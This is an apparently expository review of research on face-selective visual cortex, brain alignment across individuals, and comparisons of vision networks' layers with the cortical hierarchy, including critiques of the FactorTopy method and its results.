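A brain scan can show that a region is active while someone looks at a face, but not whether the region contributes to seeing it. Electrical stimulation tests this more directly. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, patients with electrodes in the brain looked at a human face at the bedside while researchers applied real or sham current. Of 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 were face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only with real current, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call the evidence anecdotal because time and equipment in the clinic ruled out proper controls.

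Even a well-controlled stimulation experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of one region. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that, in a single patient, stimulating any of four face-selective regions reduced face selectivity in distant ones, including some in the opposite hemisphere. When a patient sees a face as distorted during stimulation, the distortion may therefore result from changes across the whole network.

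Evidence from lesions has a similar problem. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage, a condition called prosopagnosia. Ritchie and colleagues report that most of these patients also have trouble with other kinds of object when researchers test them systematically, although textbooks often cite the condition as evidence for a dedicated face system.

### Specialised regions or a distributed code

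One view is that the fusiform face area (FFA) is a specialised part of the brain that mainly processes faces. The other is that information about any kind of object is spread over a wide area, and the FFA is just where the response to faces is strongest. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues could tell what kind of object a person was viewing from the pattern of activity across ventral temporal cortex. They could still do this after excluding the voxels that responded most to that category.

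van Dyck and colleagues compared the two views using non-negative matrix factorisation. If regions are specialised, a few components should describe each one, and those components should stay inside it. If the code is distributed, the components should cross category boundaries and spread over the cortex. They analysed the four people who completed NSD and kept only the components that appeared in all four. This left 8 in the FFA, 20 in the EBA and 10 in the PPA. The most consistent ones matched the names of the regions, but the FFA also had components for animals, food and text. Components from one region helped to predict responses in others as well.

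These extra components could have come from weakly selective voxels at the edges of each region. If so, the most selective voxels should depend on fewer components. There was almost no such relationship in the EBA and PPA (correlations of −0.03 and −0.01), and only a weak one in the FFA (0.23, not statistically significant). The researchers conclude that both views are partly right, because components form clusters within the named regions and also extend as broad maps beyond them. Voxels are too large to show what single neurons do, since a mixture of face neurons and food neurons would look much the same as neurons that respond to both.

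Ritchie and colleagues are more critical of the category labels. They took a face-selective region from another fMRI dataset, THINGS, and found that it responded far more strongly to nine face concepts than to nine object concepts, as expected. But when they ranked its responses to all 720 concepts in the dataset, the responses declined gradually with no clear boundary, and the top ten included animals and body parts as well as faces. They propose that the cortex represents what matters for behaviour, such as social interaction, and that its responses should change with a person's goals. NSD and THINGS each used a single task, so neither can be used to test whether responses change with goals.

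Another question is whether the FFA's preference requires anything specific to faces. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from random starting weights to predict responses in the FFA, the EBA, the VWFA and RSC. They then looked for the labelled parts of new photographs that best matched each model voxel's activity. For the FFA the best match was "head", with a median overlap of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Overlap here is the area shared by the voxel's active patch and the labelled object, divided by the area that either covers.)

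They then retrained the FFA network without any images of people. "Head" was still the best match, although the median overlap fell to about 0.08. The number of head-selective model voxels fell only from 2,192 to 1,935. Removing animals as well didn't change the overall result. A network can therefore learn most of the FFA's preference from the region's responses to everything else, which suggests that the FFA responds to visual patterns that faces have more of than other things do. In the retrained network, the images that most strongly activated model voxels included concentric circles, which earlier studies had found to activate the real FFA.

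This result fits the gradual ranking in the THINGS data and makes it hard to defend a strictly modular account of fMRI responses in the FFA. Region names are still useful for locating the strongest responses, but they are a much less reliable guide to what a region does not respond to.

### From a response back to a picture

Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for reasoning from activity in a region to what someone is seeing or thinking. That faces activate the FFA doesn't show that whatever activates the FFA is a face. Bayes' rule gives the missing quantities:

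P(face | strong) = P(strong | face) P(face) / [P(strong | face) P(face) + P(strong | no face) P(no face)]

Suppose the FFA responds strongly to 90% of pictures with a face and 10% of pictures without one. If half the pictures in a set contain a face, 90% of strong responses come from pictures with a face. Now suppose only 5% of the pictures contain a face. Pictures with a face that evoke a strong response make up 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of the set, and pictures without a face that evoke one make up 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%. Only 4.5/14, or 32%, of strong responses now come from pictures with a face, even though the region is just as selective as before. In a set of satellite photographs, which practically never contain a face, nearly all strong responses would come from pictures without one.

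If the region were more selective, so that only 1% of pictures without faces produced a strong response, the 32% would rise to 83%. The true figure is hard to know because it depends on which pictures without faces are in the set, and it may also depend on the viewer. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists studies that link expertise in cars, birds or chess to greater selectivity for them in the FFA. Some researchers conclude that the region handles expert recognition of any kind. Others object that some of the objects people were trained to recognize looked like faces, and *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* examines this question for Greebles, a family of artificial objects.

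Combining regions helps less if their mistakes are correlated. If 5% of images show faces, the odds of a face are 1 to 19. A strong FFA response multiplies them by 0.90/0.10 = 9, giving 9 to 19. If a strong OFA response multiplied them by another 5, they would be 45 to 19, or a 70% chance of a face. This calculation assumes that the two regions make independent mistakes, but the components that van Dyck and colleagues found in several regions suggest that they often don't.

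Some of the variation in the FFA's response comes from bodies, animals, food and text, so a vision model could predict that response well by tracking those well and faces only moderately. The model's predicted responses to pictures chosen to test for faces, including pictures of round, skin-coloured things that aren't faces, give more information about whether it represents faces than the score does.

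### Finer descriptions than the names

If the names are too coarse, researchers can describe each region by many smaller patterns of activity. *BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) automates this for the whole visual cortex. It breaks each region's responses into components with several methods, including sparse autoencoders, and collects the images that activate each component most. A vision-language model captions these images, and a language model suggests what they share. The suggestions form a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts, and a vision-language model then checks which apply to each image.

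A component's score for a concept is the share of its top images that show the concept, adjusted upward for rare concepts. On average, the best combination of methods found 250 concepts per person with a score above 0.5. In the EBA these included surfing, tennis, jumping and tooth-brushing, and in the PPA they included landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture. Not every concept appears in every person.

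The total of 250 depends heavily on simulated data, and was 105 with measured responses alone. Each person viewed about 10,000 images, and the team added 120,000 more with responses predicted by an encoding model. The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient. Because the adjustment can double a rare concept's score, a concept may reach the threshold when only a quarter of the top images show it. The top images are the top 0.2%, or about twenty of the measured photographs for each person. Wasserman and colleagues say that confirming the new concepts will take targeted experiments.

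Khosla and Wehbe trained a network on voxels from the whole ventral pathway and found that faces, bodies, text and food activated the most voxels. They found no sign of voxels or regions devoted to the thousands of other concepts they tested. This is compatible with the results above, because a pattern spread over many voxels can correspond to surfing even if no single voxel does. In the measured BrainExplore data, single voxels matched 42 concepts and sparse autoencoder components matched 104. When comparing models, averaging over the EBA therefore discards distinctions still present in its separate voxels.

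In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) start instead from a vision model, DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They rewrite its patch features as mixtures of 1,000 learned visual patterns, called prototypes, and fit a linear map from the prototypes to voxels. Across eight regions, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.394 with measured responses, compared with 0.338 for the original features. The highest-weighted prototypes mostly match the regions' names, with faces in the OFA and sports scenes in the EBA. In one participant, though, the top four prototypes for each region gave only about half the correlation of the full set. A short description of the images that most strongly activate these regions therefore leaves out much of what makes their responses predictable.

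Food was unexpectedly common among the VWFA's top prototypes. Chen and colleagues suggest that dense textures and repeated circles in pictures of food resemble lettering. A simpler possibility is that the NSD localiser, which had no food category, assigned food-responsive voxels to the word region because they also responded somewhat more to letters than to faces or houses.

The team also edited images by changing their prototypes. Strengthening the face prototypes raised the predicted responses of face regions by a relative 0.81, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen prototypes. No one viewed the edited images in a scanner, so the experiment tests the fitted model and gives only indirect evidence about the brain.

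Unlike the original names, these finer labels depend on neural networks. BrainExplore uses CLIP and a vision-language model to label its images, and the prototypes come from DINOv3. Even van Dyck and colleagues, who asked 38 people to describe the top images, used CLIP to choose among the descriptions. If researchers use these labels to describe CLIP or a DINO model, some of the agreement may be circular.

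Mehta and colleagues avoid this problem by describing regions in terms of simple image computations. An AI agent wrote and revised a program over 600 rounds, without training a network, and a regression linked the program's output to LAION-fMRI responses. The final version has 14 computations, including one that measures the strength of edges at different angles and scales, one that measures how sharply contours bend, and one, called channel correlations, that records which image features tend to occur together. When they tested the program on NSD, its average correlation in ventral visual cortex was 0.317, higher than that of any classical hand-designed features they tried but lower than AlexNet's.

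The program also shows how the regions differ. Contour curvature accounts for 5% or less of the prediction in V1 to V4 and for 15% in the FFA. A computation that sorts local shading into shapes such as ridges and pits accounts for 38% in V1 and 15% in the PPA. The computations mostly predict the same part of the response, and these percentages divide the credit for it among them, so removing one computation usually changes little. The clearest exception is channel correlations, which add 4.9% in the FFA that no other computation supplies and nothing in V1 to V3. A vision model could therefore improve its FFA score by representing curves and combinations of features well, even if it cannot detect faces.

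### Images made to excite a region

Bladon and Bent ask what a fitted model of the brain treats as the ideal picture for each region. They use TRIBE v2, an encoding model from Meta that predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex, here from the features of a video model called V-JEPA 2. Starting from a random image, they repeatedly adjust it to increase

(mean predicted response in the region) − (mean predicted response elsewhere)

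with a small penalty to discourage artificial-looking fine texture. Both networks stay fixed, and only the image changes. They ran 3,000 steps for each image and made five images for each of seven regions.

Many of the images match textbook descriptions of their regions. Images for V1 are full of small edges, and images for V4 contain curves two to three times larger. Images for the FFA contain eyes, noses and jawlines. The middle temporal area (MT) responds to motion, and its still images have streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The match is less clear for the PPA, whose images consist of straight lines that don't obviously resemble a place. V3 is also hard to separate from its neighbour V4. The best image for V3 had a predicted response of 0.179 in V3 and 0.251 in V4.

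| Image | Predicted FFA response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Image optimised for the FFA | 0.339 |

The optimised image has about four times the predicted response of the photograph. Bladon and Bent don't conclude from this that it is more of a face. The procedure searches for whatever raises the prediction, and it can exploit quirks of V-JEPA 2 that have no counterpart in the brain. They tried only one photograph and one drawing, so the size of the gap is uncertain. All the responses are also predictions, so we can't tell whether the real FFA would respond as strongly until someone shows such images to people in a scanner. For now, a high predicted FFA response is easier to trust for an ordinary photograph, similar to those used to fit the encoding model, than for an image very different from them.

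## How far the reference is the same in different people

The FFA's position, size and outline vary between people, so comparing vision models against one person's responses might give a different result from comparing them against another's. How much this matters depends on what has to match. Two brains have the same anatomy if each point on one has a counterpart on the other after software aligns their folds. They have the same named regions if a localiser finds, say, an FFA in both, even if its location differs slightly. They have the same response dimensions if their responses to a series of images match after a fitted rotation, even though no voxel in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other.

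### Hyperalignment

Hyperalignment is the standard way of fitting such rotations. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, describe the usual version, which has four steps:

1. Everyone views the same images or film in the scanner. Person i's responses form a table Bᵢ, with a row per image or moment and a column per voxel.
2. For each person, the procedure looks for an orthogonal matrix Rᵢ, which can rotate and reflect the responses but not stretch them. It chooses the matrices that minimise Σ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖², where M is the average of all the rotated tables. Because M depends on the rotations, the procedure aligns one person at a time to the average so far and then repeats.
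3. The columns of M are the axes of the common space. Each is a weighted mix of voxels, with different weights for each person.
4. Researchers apply the same rotations to responses that they did not use for fitting, and check whether different people's responses to the same image now agree.

Suppose one person's two voxels respond (1, 0) to an edge image and (0, 1) to a face, and another person's two voxels respond (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) to the same images. The voxels don't correspond one to one, but a 45-degree rotation converts the first person's responses into the second's. If a new image evokes (0.6, 0.8) in the first person, the same rotation predicts (−0.14, 0.99) in the second. Testing the rotation requires a new image because, with many voxels and few images, a rotation can align noise.

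Rotations leave the distances between responses unchanged, so if two people's responses differ in which images are alike, a rotation can't remove the difference. To cover the whole cortex, Haxby and colleagues fit rotations in small overlapping patches and combine them, which mixes only nearby voxels. They then tried to identify short segments of a film from one person's responses by using other people's responses. Accuracy averaged 1.0% with anatomical alignment and 13.7% with hyperalignment, compared with a chance level below 0.1%. They also used the rotations to predict a person's face-selectivity map from other people's localiser data. In the rear part of ventral temporal cortex, the predicted maps had local correlations above 0.80 with the person's own map.

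The rotations depend on what people viewed. Those fitted to a varied film work in other experiments, but those fitted to a few kinds of stimulus generalise poorly. The common space also lacks the labels that made the brain attractive as a reference. Rotating all its axes together leaves distances unchanged, so no single axis is "the face axis". Researchers have to restore the labels by projecting each person's localiser results into the space.

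### How many dimensions people share

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, measured how far the agreement extends in NSD. They compared two sets of responses to the same images, either from one person who saw the images twice or from two people. They used some of the images to find and rank the directions along which the two sets varied together most strongly. They then measured how much the sets varied together along each direction on the remaining images. Noise contributes nothing to this measure on average.

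Within one person, the variance at rank k fell roughly as k^−1.6, so the hundredth dimension had about 1/1,600 of the variance of the first. This power law continued over nearly four orders of magnitude, or close to ten thousand dimensions. Gauthaman and colleagues call it scale-free because the signal does not suddenly stop at any rank.

Two people could have the same curve and still use different dimensions, so the team also compared the variance that two people share at each rank with the variance that is reliable within each person. The two were close over many ranks, although variance specific to one person gradually increased. This comparison covers only slightly more than two orders of magnitude because it relies on the 766 images that all eight participants viewed at least twice. The claim that people share thousands of dimensions is therefore an extrapolation from a few hundred.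 The team found a similar shared spectrum in the THINGS dataset. The slope alone is weak evidence about vision, since a frontal region had a similar slope with about a tenth of the variance.

With anatomical alignment alone, shared variance was detectable in only about ten dimensions. If the k^−1.6 law held exactly, the first ten of 10,000 dimensions would contain about 82% of the variance, though this figure is rough because the exponent depends on the method of estimation. Measures that weight dimensions by their variance, such as RSA, mostly reflect these leading dimensions. A coarse comparison between models may therefore give the same result in a different participant without any rotation, but finer distinctions probably need one.

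### A common geometry without shared images

Image-based hyperalignment finds the rotation that aligns two people's brain responses by matching their responses to the same images. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tested whether the rotation can be found without this matching, as earlier work had done for neural networks.

For each NSD participant, the researchers gave more weight to voxels with repeatable responses, compressed the responses, and trained a small network to convert them into lists of 128 numbers that were similar for repeats of an image and dissimilar for different images. The training used only images unique to that person. To find a rotation between two people, the researchers grouped each person's images into clusters, matched the clusters by their distances from one another, and refined the match step by step.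 They repeated this from different starting points and kept the rotations most consistent across people, so that going from A to B to C gave nearly the same result as going directly from A to C. They then combined these into one rotation per person.

The test used 515 images that all eight people had viewed three times and that were not used in the fitting. For each image, the researchers took one person's rotated response and found the closest response in another person. That closest response was to the same image 82% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. The researchers also predicted the same 128 numbers from the final layers of three vision models and a language model that received captions.

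| Source of the prediction | Map to the other person's responses | Matched images used to fit it | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another brain | One rotation per person | None | 82% |
| Another brain | Rotation | Up to 485 | 88% |
| Another brain | Ridge regression | Up to 485 | 89% |
| DINOv2 | Ridge regression | The person's own, up to 9,000 | 51% |
| A large vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | Nearly rigid | The person's own, up to 9,000 | 29% |

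The nearly rigid map can rotate a model's features and drop extra dimensions, but it can't stretch the ones it keeps. The 51% and 29% are the best scores for each kind of map and come from different models. DINOv2 itself scored 24% with the nearly rigid map.

The maps for the models were fitted on matched images, and ridge regression could stretch the features as well as rotate them. Even with these advantages, the models did worse than the brains. When the maps between brains were also fitted on matched images, ridge regression did barely better than a rotation. This suggests that people's responses differ mostly by a rotation, while model features also need rescaling.

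The comparison is less fair in its inputs to those maps. Every brain's responses went through the same kind of encoder, trained with the same objective, which may have made the spaces more alike than the underlying responses. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated this effect from the brains' own similarity, and that good retrieval doesn't prove that distances match. They also used only the models' final layers, whereas the brain data ran from V1 to high-level regions. Early visual detail helps with this task. Using V1 alone, the researchers could still match one person's responses to two showings of an image 54% of the time, compared with 82% for the full set of voxels. A model's final layer may have discarded much of that detail, so adding earlier layers could narrow the gap. The results show that these brains resemble one another more than they resemble the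 final layers of four models, but they don't set a limit on how well a whole vision model could do.

The shared space also worked for measured voxels. For the four people who completed NSD, the team fitted a map from the space to each person's voxels, then used it to predict that person's responses from someone else's. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.350 with the measured responses, about 81% of the 0.431 obtained when the input came from the same person.

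### Across datasets

All eight NSD participants used the same scanner, did the same task and viewed photographs from the same collection. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues, 2026) combines eight datasets with different scanners, tasks and stimuli, including short videos. The datasets list 93 participants but include only 77 individuals, because some people took part in more than one. A single network predicts the CLIP vector of the image or video from responses in 379 anatomically defined brain regions.

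This network can be applied to people it wasn't trained on, without fitting a rotation to each person. The researchers left out one dataset at a time and trained on a growing number of the others. In all seven cases, accuracy on the left-out dataset was higher by the end than at the start, by between 11% and 92% of its starting value. Some information must therefore be in roughly corresponding places in different brains. The gain may come from the quantity of training data as much as from its variety, because both increased together.

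The evidence for a common geometry is weaker. Khajehnejad and colleagues grouped the stimuli into categories and measured the distances between categories in the predicted vectors. These distances correlated at 0.61 to 0.88 between datasets, but only five pairs of datasets had enough categories in common to compare. More importantly, the network was trained to reproduce CLIP's vectors for every dataset, so the common geometry could have come from CLIP. The researchers acknowledge this and propose comparing the raw responses with CLIP, other vision models and human similarity judgements. The NSD rotations are better evidence about brains because no vision model was used to define them.

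### How much regions vary

Even regions that everyone has differ considerably in size. *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity* measured the part of V1 that covers the central 8 degrees of vision in 29 people. It ranged from 832 to 1,776 mm² per hemisphere, while total cortical area varied by only 50%. The smallest V1 still had a complete but compressed map. *Visual field map size constrains working memory precision* (Tardiff, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also found a roughly twofold range for V1 in 24 people, and more than an eightfold range for some maps in parietal cortex. The layout can vary too. *Variability of visual field maps in human early extrastriate cortex* compared the maps of 181 people with their average and argues that the differences challenge the standard account of V2 and V3.

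A person with twice as much V1 has about twice as many V1 voxels, so comparing models by a cosine over all voxels gives edges more weight for that person, as in the earlier example with nine edge voxels and one face voxel. Weighting each region equally would remove this effect.

Category regions are harder to locate from anatomy. Rosenke, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex*, ran localisers on 19 people. They found the PPA in all 19, but found one of the word regions in only 16 left hemispheres and 5 right ones. They lined up the brains by their folds and used 18 people to predict where each region would be in the remaining person. They scored the overlap between the predicted and actual regions as twice the shared area divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The best scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.60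 depending on the region, with word regions and some face regions at the low end.

Some of this mismatch is measurement error. Category maps from separate runs in the same person had overlaps of only 0.4 to 0.77, and small regions tend to score badly because a slight shift removes most of the overlap. But when Rosenke and colleagues used the atlas to place face regions in a new person, only 52% to 72% of the voxels inside responded most strongly to faces. A model's "FFA score" based on such an atlas would therefore partly measure how well it predicts neighbouring cortex.

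Even the number of face regions varies between people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, marked face-selective regions by hand in 1,053 people. About 69% of hemispheres had two separate regions on the fusiform gyrus, 27% had two that touched, and fewer than 5% had only one. In a subset of people with separate regions, the cortex between them responded more to bodies than to faces. Averaging across people can blur the two regions and the cortex between them into a single fusiform face area.

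The reference also varies with experience and language. People who can't read don't have a word region. Blauch, Plaut and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex*, note that this region tends to be on the right in people whose language areas are on the right.

### What one person's map can stand for

Most detailed maps of responses to photographs come from only a few people. NSD has eight participants and LAION-fMRI has five. Studies that mark face regions person by person typically have 10 to 50, according to Chen, Liu and colleagues. Using thousands of images per person makes each fit more reliable but reveals little about how much brains differ between people. If 69% of people had some feature, eight people chosen at random would all have it about 5% of the time, so finding it in all eight NSD participants doesn't show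 that it is universal.

For comparing models, though, some differences between people cancel out. Suppose a second person's responses Y₂ are exactly the first person's after a rotation, so that Y₂ = Y₁R. With centred data and the same λ for every voxel, ridge regression gives the weights

W₂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY₁R = W₁R

Every model's predictions then undergo the same rotation, so all distances and cosines between models are the same in both people. The scores of individual voxels and regions can still differ between the two people, because the rotation moves information from one voxel or region to another.

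The reference is only approximately the same in different people. One well-measured person can reasonably stand in for others for judging whether two models are broadly close or far apart across visual cortex, but isn't enough to establish a model's FFA score or a small difference between two similar models. *AlignedCut* uses a single NSD participant, so its broad comparisons are better supported than its claims about particular regions.

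To check whether a difference between models holds across people, researchers should fit every model separately in each person, locate the regions with that person's own localiser, and report how many people show the same difference. If two models were equal and the errors in different people were independent, all eight NSD participants would favour the same model in only 1 case in 128.

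## Placing a network's layers on the cortex

Researchers can study how a network's processing unfolds from layer to layer by finding which layer best predicts each voxel and colouring a map of the cortex accordingly. A single prediction score for the whole network doesn't show this. If early layers best predict V1 and late layers best predict the face and body regions, the network's stages follow the textbook order of the visual areas. In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) reported a pattern of this kind for convolutional networks. Simple features from early layers best predicted the first visual areas, and more complex ones predicted areas further along the ventral pathway.

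Ten years later, Yang, Gee and Shi, who also wrote *AlignedCut*, used such maps to compare networks in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*. They call their method FactorTopy. They argue that networks with the same architecture can predict the brain about equally well and still have very different layer maps, depending on how they were trained.

### How FactorTopy picks features for a voxel

The twelve layers of a ViT-B/16 together produce about 1.8 million numbers per image, and the training set has only about 22,000 trials. An unrestricted regression would have far too much freedom. FactorTopy therefore splits the choice of features for each voxel i into four smaller choices:

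1. *Location.* It picks one point uᵢ in the image and reads the patch features there, blending neighbouring patches if the point falls between them.
2. *Layer.* It gives each layer l a weight ωᵢₗ between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1.
3. *Token type.* A number αᵢ between 0 and 1 sets how much comes from the class token, and the rest comes from the patch.
4. *Channels.* A list of weights wᵢ, as in any encoding model, turns the selected features into a predicted response.

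The full prediction is

vᵢ = Σₗ ωᵢₗ [(1 − αᵢ) pₗ(uᵢ) + αᵢ cₗ]

yᵢ = vᵢ · wᵢ + bᵢ

where pₗ(uᵢ) is the patch vector of layer l at the chosen point and cₗ is that layer's class token. Adding up layers like this makes sense only if a given channel represents the same thing in all of them, which it doesn't. The method therefore first passes each layer through its own learned transformation into a shared set of channels.

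Suppose a voxel has a weight of 0.75 on layer 4 and 0.25 on layer 5, with α = 0.2. If one shared channel has patch values of 2 in layer 4 and 4 in layer 5, and a class token value of 1 in both, then v = 0.75(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.25(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 2.2. With a channel weight of 0.5 and a constant of 0.1, the predicted response is 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.1 = 1.2.

The first three choices come from small networks that receive only the voxel's position in the brain. Neighbouring voxels have nearly the same position, so they get nearly the same location, layer weights and token type. Only the channel weights can vary freely from one voxel to the next. Yang and colleagues argue that treating voxels independently wastes signal, because nearby voxels tend to do similar things. However, this design partly builds in the smoothness of the resulting map, so that smoothness isn't evidence that the network's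 layers correspond to smooth patches of cortex.

The map shows each voxel in the colour of its highest-weighted layer, and the brightness shows how concentrated the weights are. This confidence is

sᵢ = 1 − Hᵢ / log L, with Hᵢ = −Σₗ ωᵢₗ log ωᵢₗ

where L is the number of layers and H is the entropy of the weights, a standard measure of how spread out they are. Confidence is 1 if one layer has all the weight and 0 if every layer has the same weight. If two of twelve layers have half each, it is 1 − log 2 / log 12 = 0.72. It would be 0.72 whether those were layers 6 and 7 or layers 1 and 12. Confidence also doesn't measure accuracy, so a voxel can have a bright colour and a poor prediction.

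Early in training, the method rewards spread-out layer weights, because otherwise it tends to select the last layer for every voxel. How long this reward lasts affects the final confidence, so the team used the same schedule for every network.

The layer weights contribute less to accuracy than the maps might suggest. In a test with a CLIP network, replacing them with a plain average over layers lowered R² only from 0.132 to 0.125 across visual cortex, and from 0.175 to 0.174 in the body-selective EBA. Removing the choice of location had a much larger effect, lowering R² in the lower half of V1 from 0.205 to 0.094. The learned transformations may partly substitute for the layer weights, since they can keep information from different layers in different shared channels. To check the weights, the team fitted a separate model to each layer and found that the layers with the highest weights in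 V1 and the EBA also predicted best alone. This supports the maps, but a voxel's colour may reflect only a small advantage of one layer over others.

### Working out a hierarchy slope

To compare maps numerically, Yang and colleagues reduce each voxel's layer weights to an average depth:

dᵢ = Σₗ ωᵢₗ (l − 1)/(L − 1)

The depth is 0 if all the weight is on the first layer and 1 if it is all on the last, however many layers the network has. Each voxel also gets a target depth from its region: 0 for V1, 0.33 for V2 and V3, 0.66 for the OPA and 1 for the EBA. The hierarchy slope is the slope of the line that best predicts the actual depths from the targets. A slope of 1 means that the cortex, from V1 to the EBA, spans the whole network.

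Here is an example for a network with five layers and one voxel per region.

| Region | Target depth | Layer weights | Actual depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 | 0.6 on layer 2, 0.4 on layer 3 | 0.35 |
| V2 and V3 | 0.33 | 0.2 on layer 2, 0.8 on layer 3 | 0.45 |
| OPA | 0.66 | 0.4 on layer 3, 0.6 on layer 4 | 0.65 |
| EBA | 1 | 0.6 on layer 4, 0.4 on layer 5 | 0.85 |

The targets have a mean of 0.4975 and the actual depths a mean of 0.575. Multiplying each target's difference from the target mean by the matching depth's difference from the depth mean gives products that sum to 0.283. The squared differences of the targets from their mean sum to 0.554. The slope is 0.283/0.554 = 0.51, and the line rises from 0.32 at V1 to 0.83 at the EBA.

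A network can have a low slope even when its layers are in the right order. If the four depths were 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the order would be perfect but the slope would be 0.15, because all four regions map to the last part of the network. Uncertainty also lowers the slope. A voxel with equal weight on every layer has a depth of 0.5 wherever it is in the brain, so a network whose layers were all equally good would have a slope of 0.

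The slope also depends on the order that the team assigned to the regions. Placing V1 before V2 is uncontroversial, but the OPA responds to scenes and the EBA to bodies, and neither obviously comes before the other. Giving both a target of 1 would lower the slope in the example from 0.51 to 0.41 without any change in the network.

### What the maps showed

Yang and colleagues used data from three people in NSD. They split 27,750 trials into training, validation and test sets (8:1:1), keeping all repeats of an image in the same set. They scored predictions against single trials without correcting for noise, so even the best R² is only about 0.13. All the networks in the table are vision transformers. MoCo v3 learns without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Each cell lists values from the smallest version of a network to the largest, except that the two smallest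 versions of CLIP are the same size and differ in their training data.

| Network | Hierarchy slope | Fitted depth at V1 | Fitted depth at EBA | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.11, 0.32, 0.50, 0.53 | 0.60, 0.49, 0.38, 0.35 | 0.71, 0.82, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.083, 0.117, 0.131, 0.132 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.39, 0.27 | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.83, 0.68 | 0.121, 0.117 |
| SAM | 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.67, 0.63, 0.58 | 0.82, 0.73, 0.66 | 0.111, 0.117, 0.120 |
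| DINOv2 | 0.41, 0.25, 0.16 | 0.50, 0.66, 0.76 | 0.91, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.128, 0.125, 0.123 |
| MAE | 0.32, 0.37, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.87, 0.84, 0.66 | 0.128, 0.129, 0.132 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.126, 0.127, 0.124 |

The layer map can distinguish models with the same prediction score. The largest MAE and the largest CLIP both have an R² of 0.132, but their slopes are 0.20 and 0.53, respectively.

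The paper concludes that CLIP aligns more closely with the brain's hierarchy as it gets bigger, while other networks become less aligned. However, its evidence about CLIP is mostly about the amount of training data, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of size. The four versions of CLIP learned from 1.4 million, 14 million, 140 million and about 1 billion captioned images. The first two have the same architecture, so the rise in alignment from 0.11 to 0.32 comes from the extra data. The next step, to 0.50, uses ten times more data again and also cuts the image into smaller squares. Only the last step makes the network deeper and wider, and it adds 0.03 even though the data also increases about sevenfold.

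The decline is large for DINOv2, apparently because the fitted depth at V1 moves from halfway through the network to three quarters of the way, while the depth at the EBA hardly changes. The largest DINOv2 resembles the second example above, in which the regions are in order but crowded into the late layers. In the larger versions of SAM and the ImageNet classifier, the fitted depth at the EBA instead moves to earlier layers, which suggests that their last layers have become less useful for predicting the EBA. MAE is an exception to the general claim, since its slope rises from the base to the large version before it falls. The slopes have no error bars, so small differences such as the one between 0.50 and 0.53 may not be real.

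The maps also place CLIP's last layer on the extrastriate body area and, in one participant, on the fusiform face area as well. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because captions often mention people's bodies and faces. The last layer of the ImageNet classifier maps to mid-level cortex on the outer side of the brain, and SAM's maps to mid-level parts of the ventral and parietal pathways. Yang and colleagues conclude that naming objects and outlining them are mid-level visual tasks compared with matching images to language.

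The conclusion that classification is a mid-level task seems too strong. The maps show only the highest-weighted layer, and the full set of weights for the ImageNet classifier shows that its last layer makes a small contribution almost everywhere except in the EBA and the FFA. That layer may simply have discarded detail the EBA needs while remaining mildly useful elsewhere. The last layers of DINOv2 and MAE don't appear on the map. The team attributes this to those layers specialising in filling in hidden parts of an image, which the brain doesn't need to do.

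### Fine-tuning and forgetting

The paper suggests that a network whose layers follow the brain's hierarchy may adapt to new tasks with less damage to what it has already learned. To test this, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of four base-size networks on two small datasets, one for classifying skin lesions and one for classifying land use in satellite images, with 50 training images per class. They then refitted FactorTopy to the brain responses to NSD's ordinary photographs.

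| Network | Slope before fine-tuning | R² before | R² after skin lesions | R² after satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| DINOv2 | 0.41 | 0.128 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| MAE | 0.32 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| SAM | 0.15 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.087 |

CLIP and MAE also kept the general layout of their layer maps, while DINOv2 and SAM largely lost theirs. According to the paper, this suggests that networks with a brain-like hierarchy suffer less from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns a new task.

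The results show no general relationship between a network's slope and how much of its score it kept. MAE lost the least after the satellite images, 12% of its score, although its slope was lower than DINOv2's. DINOv2 had the second-highest slope and lost the most, 36%. The rank correlation between slope and the share of the score kept was zero, though four networks are too few to rule out a relationship.

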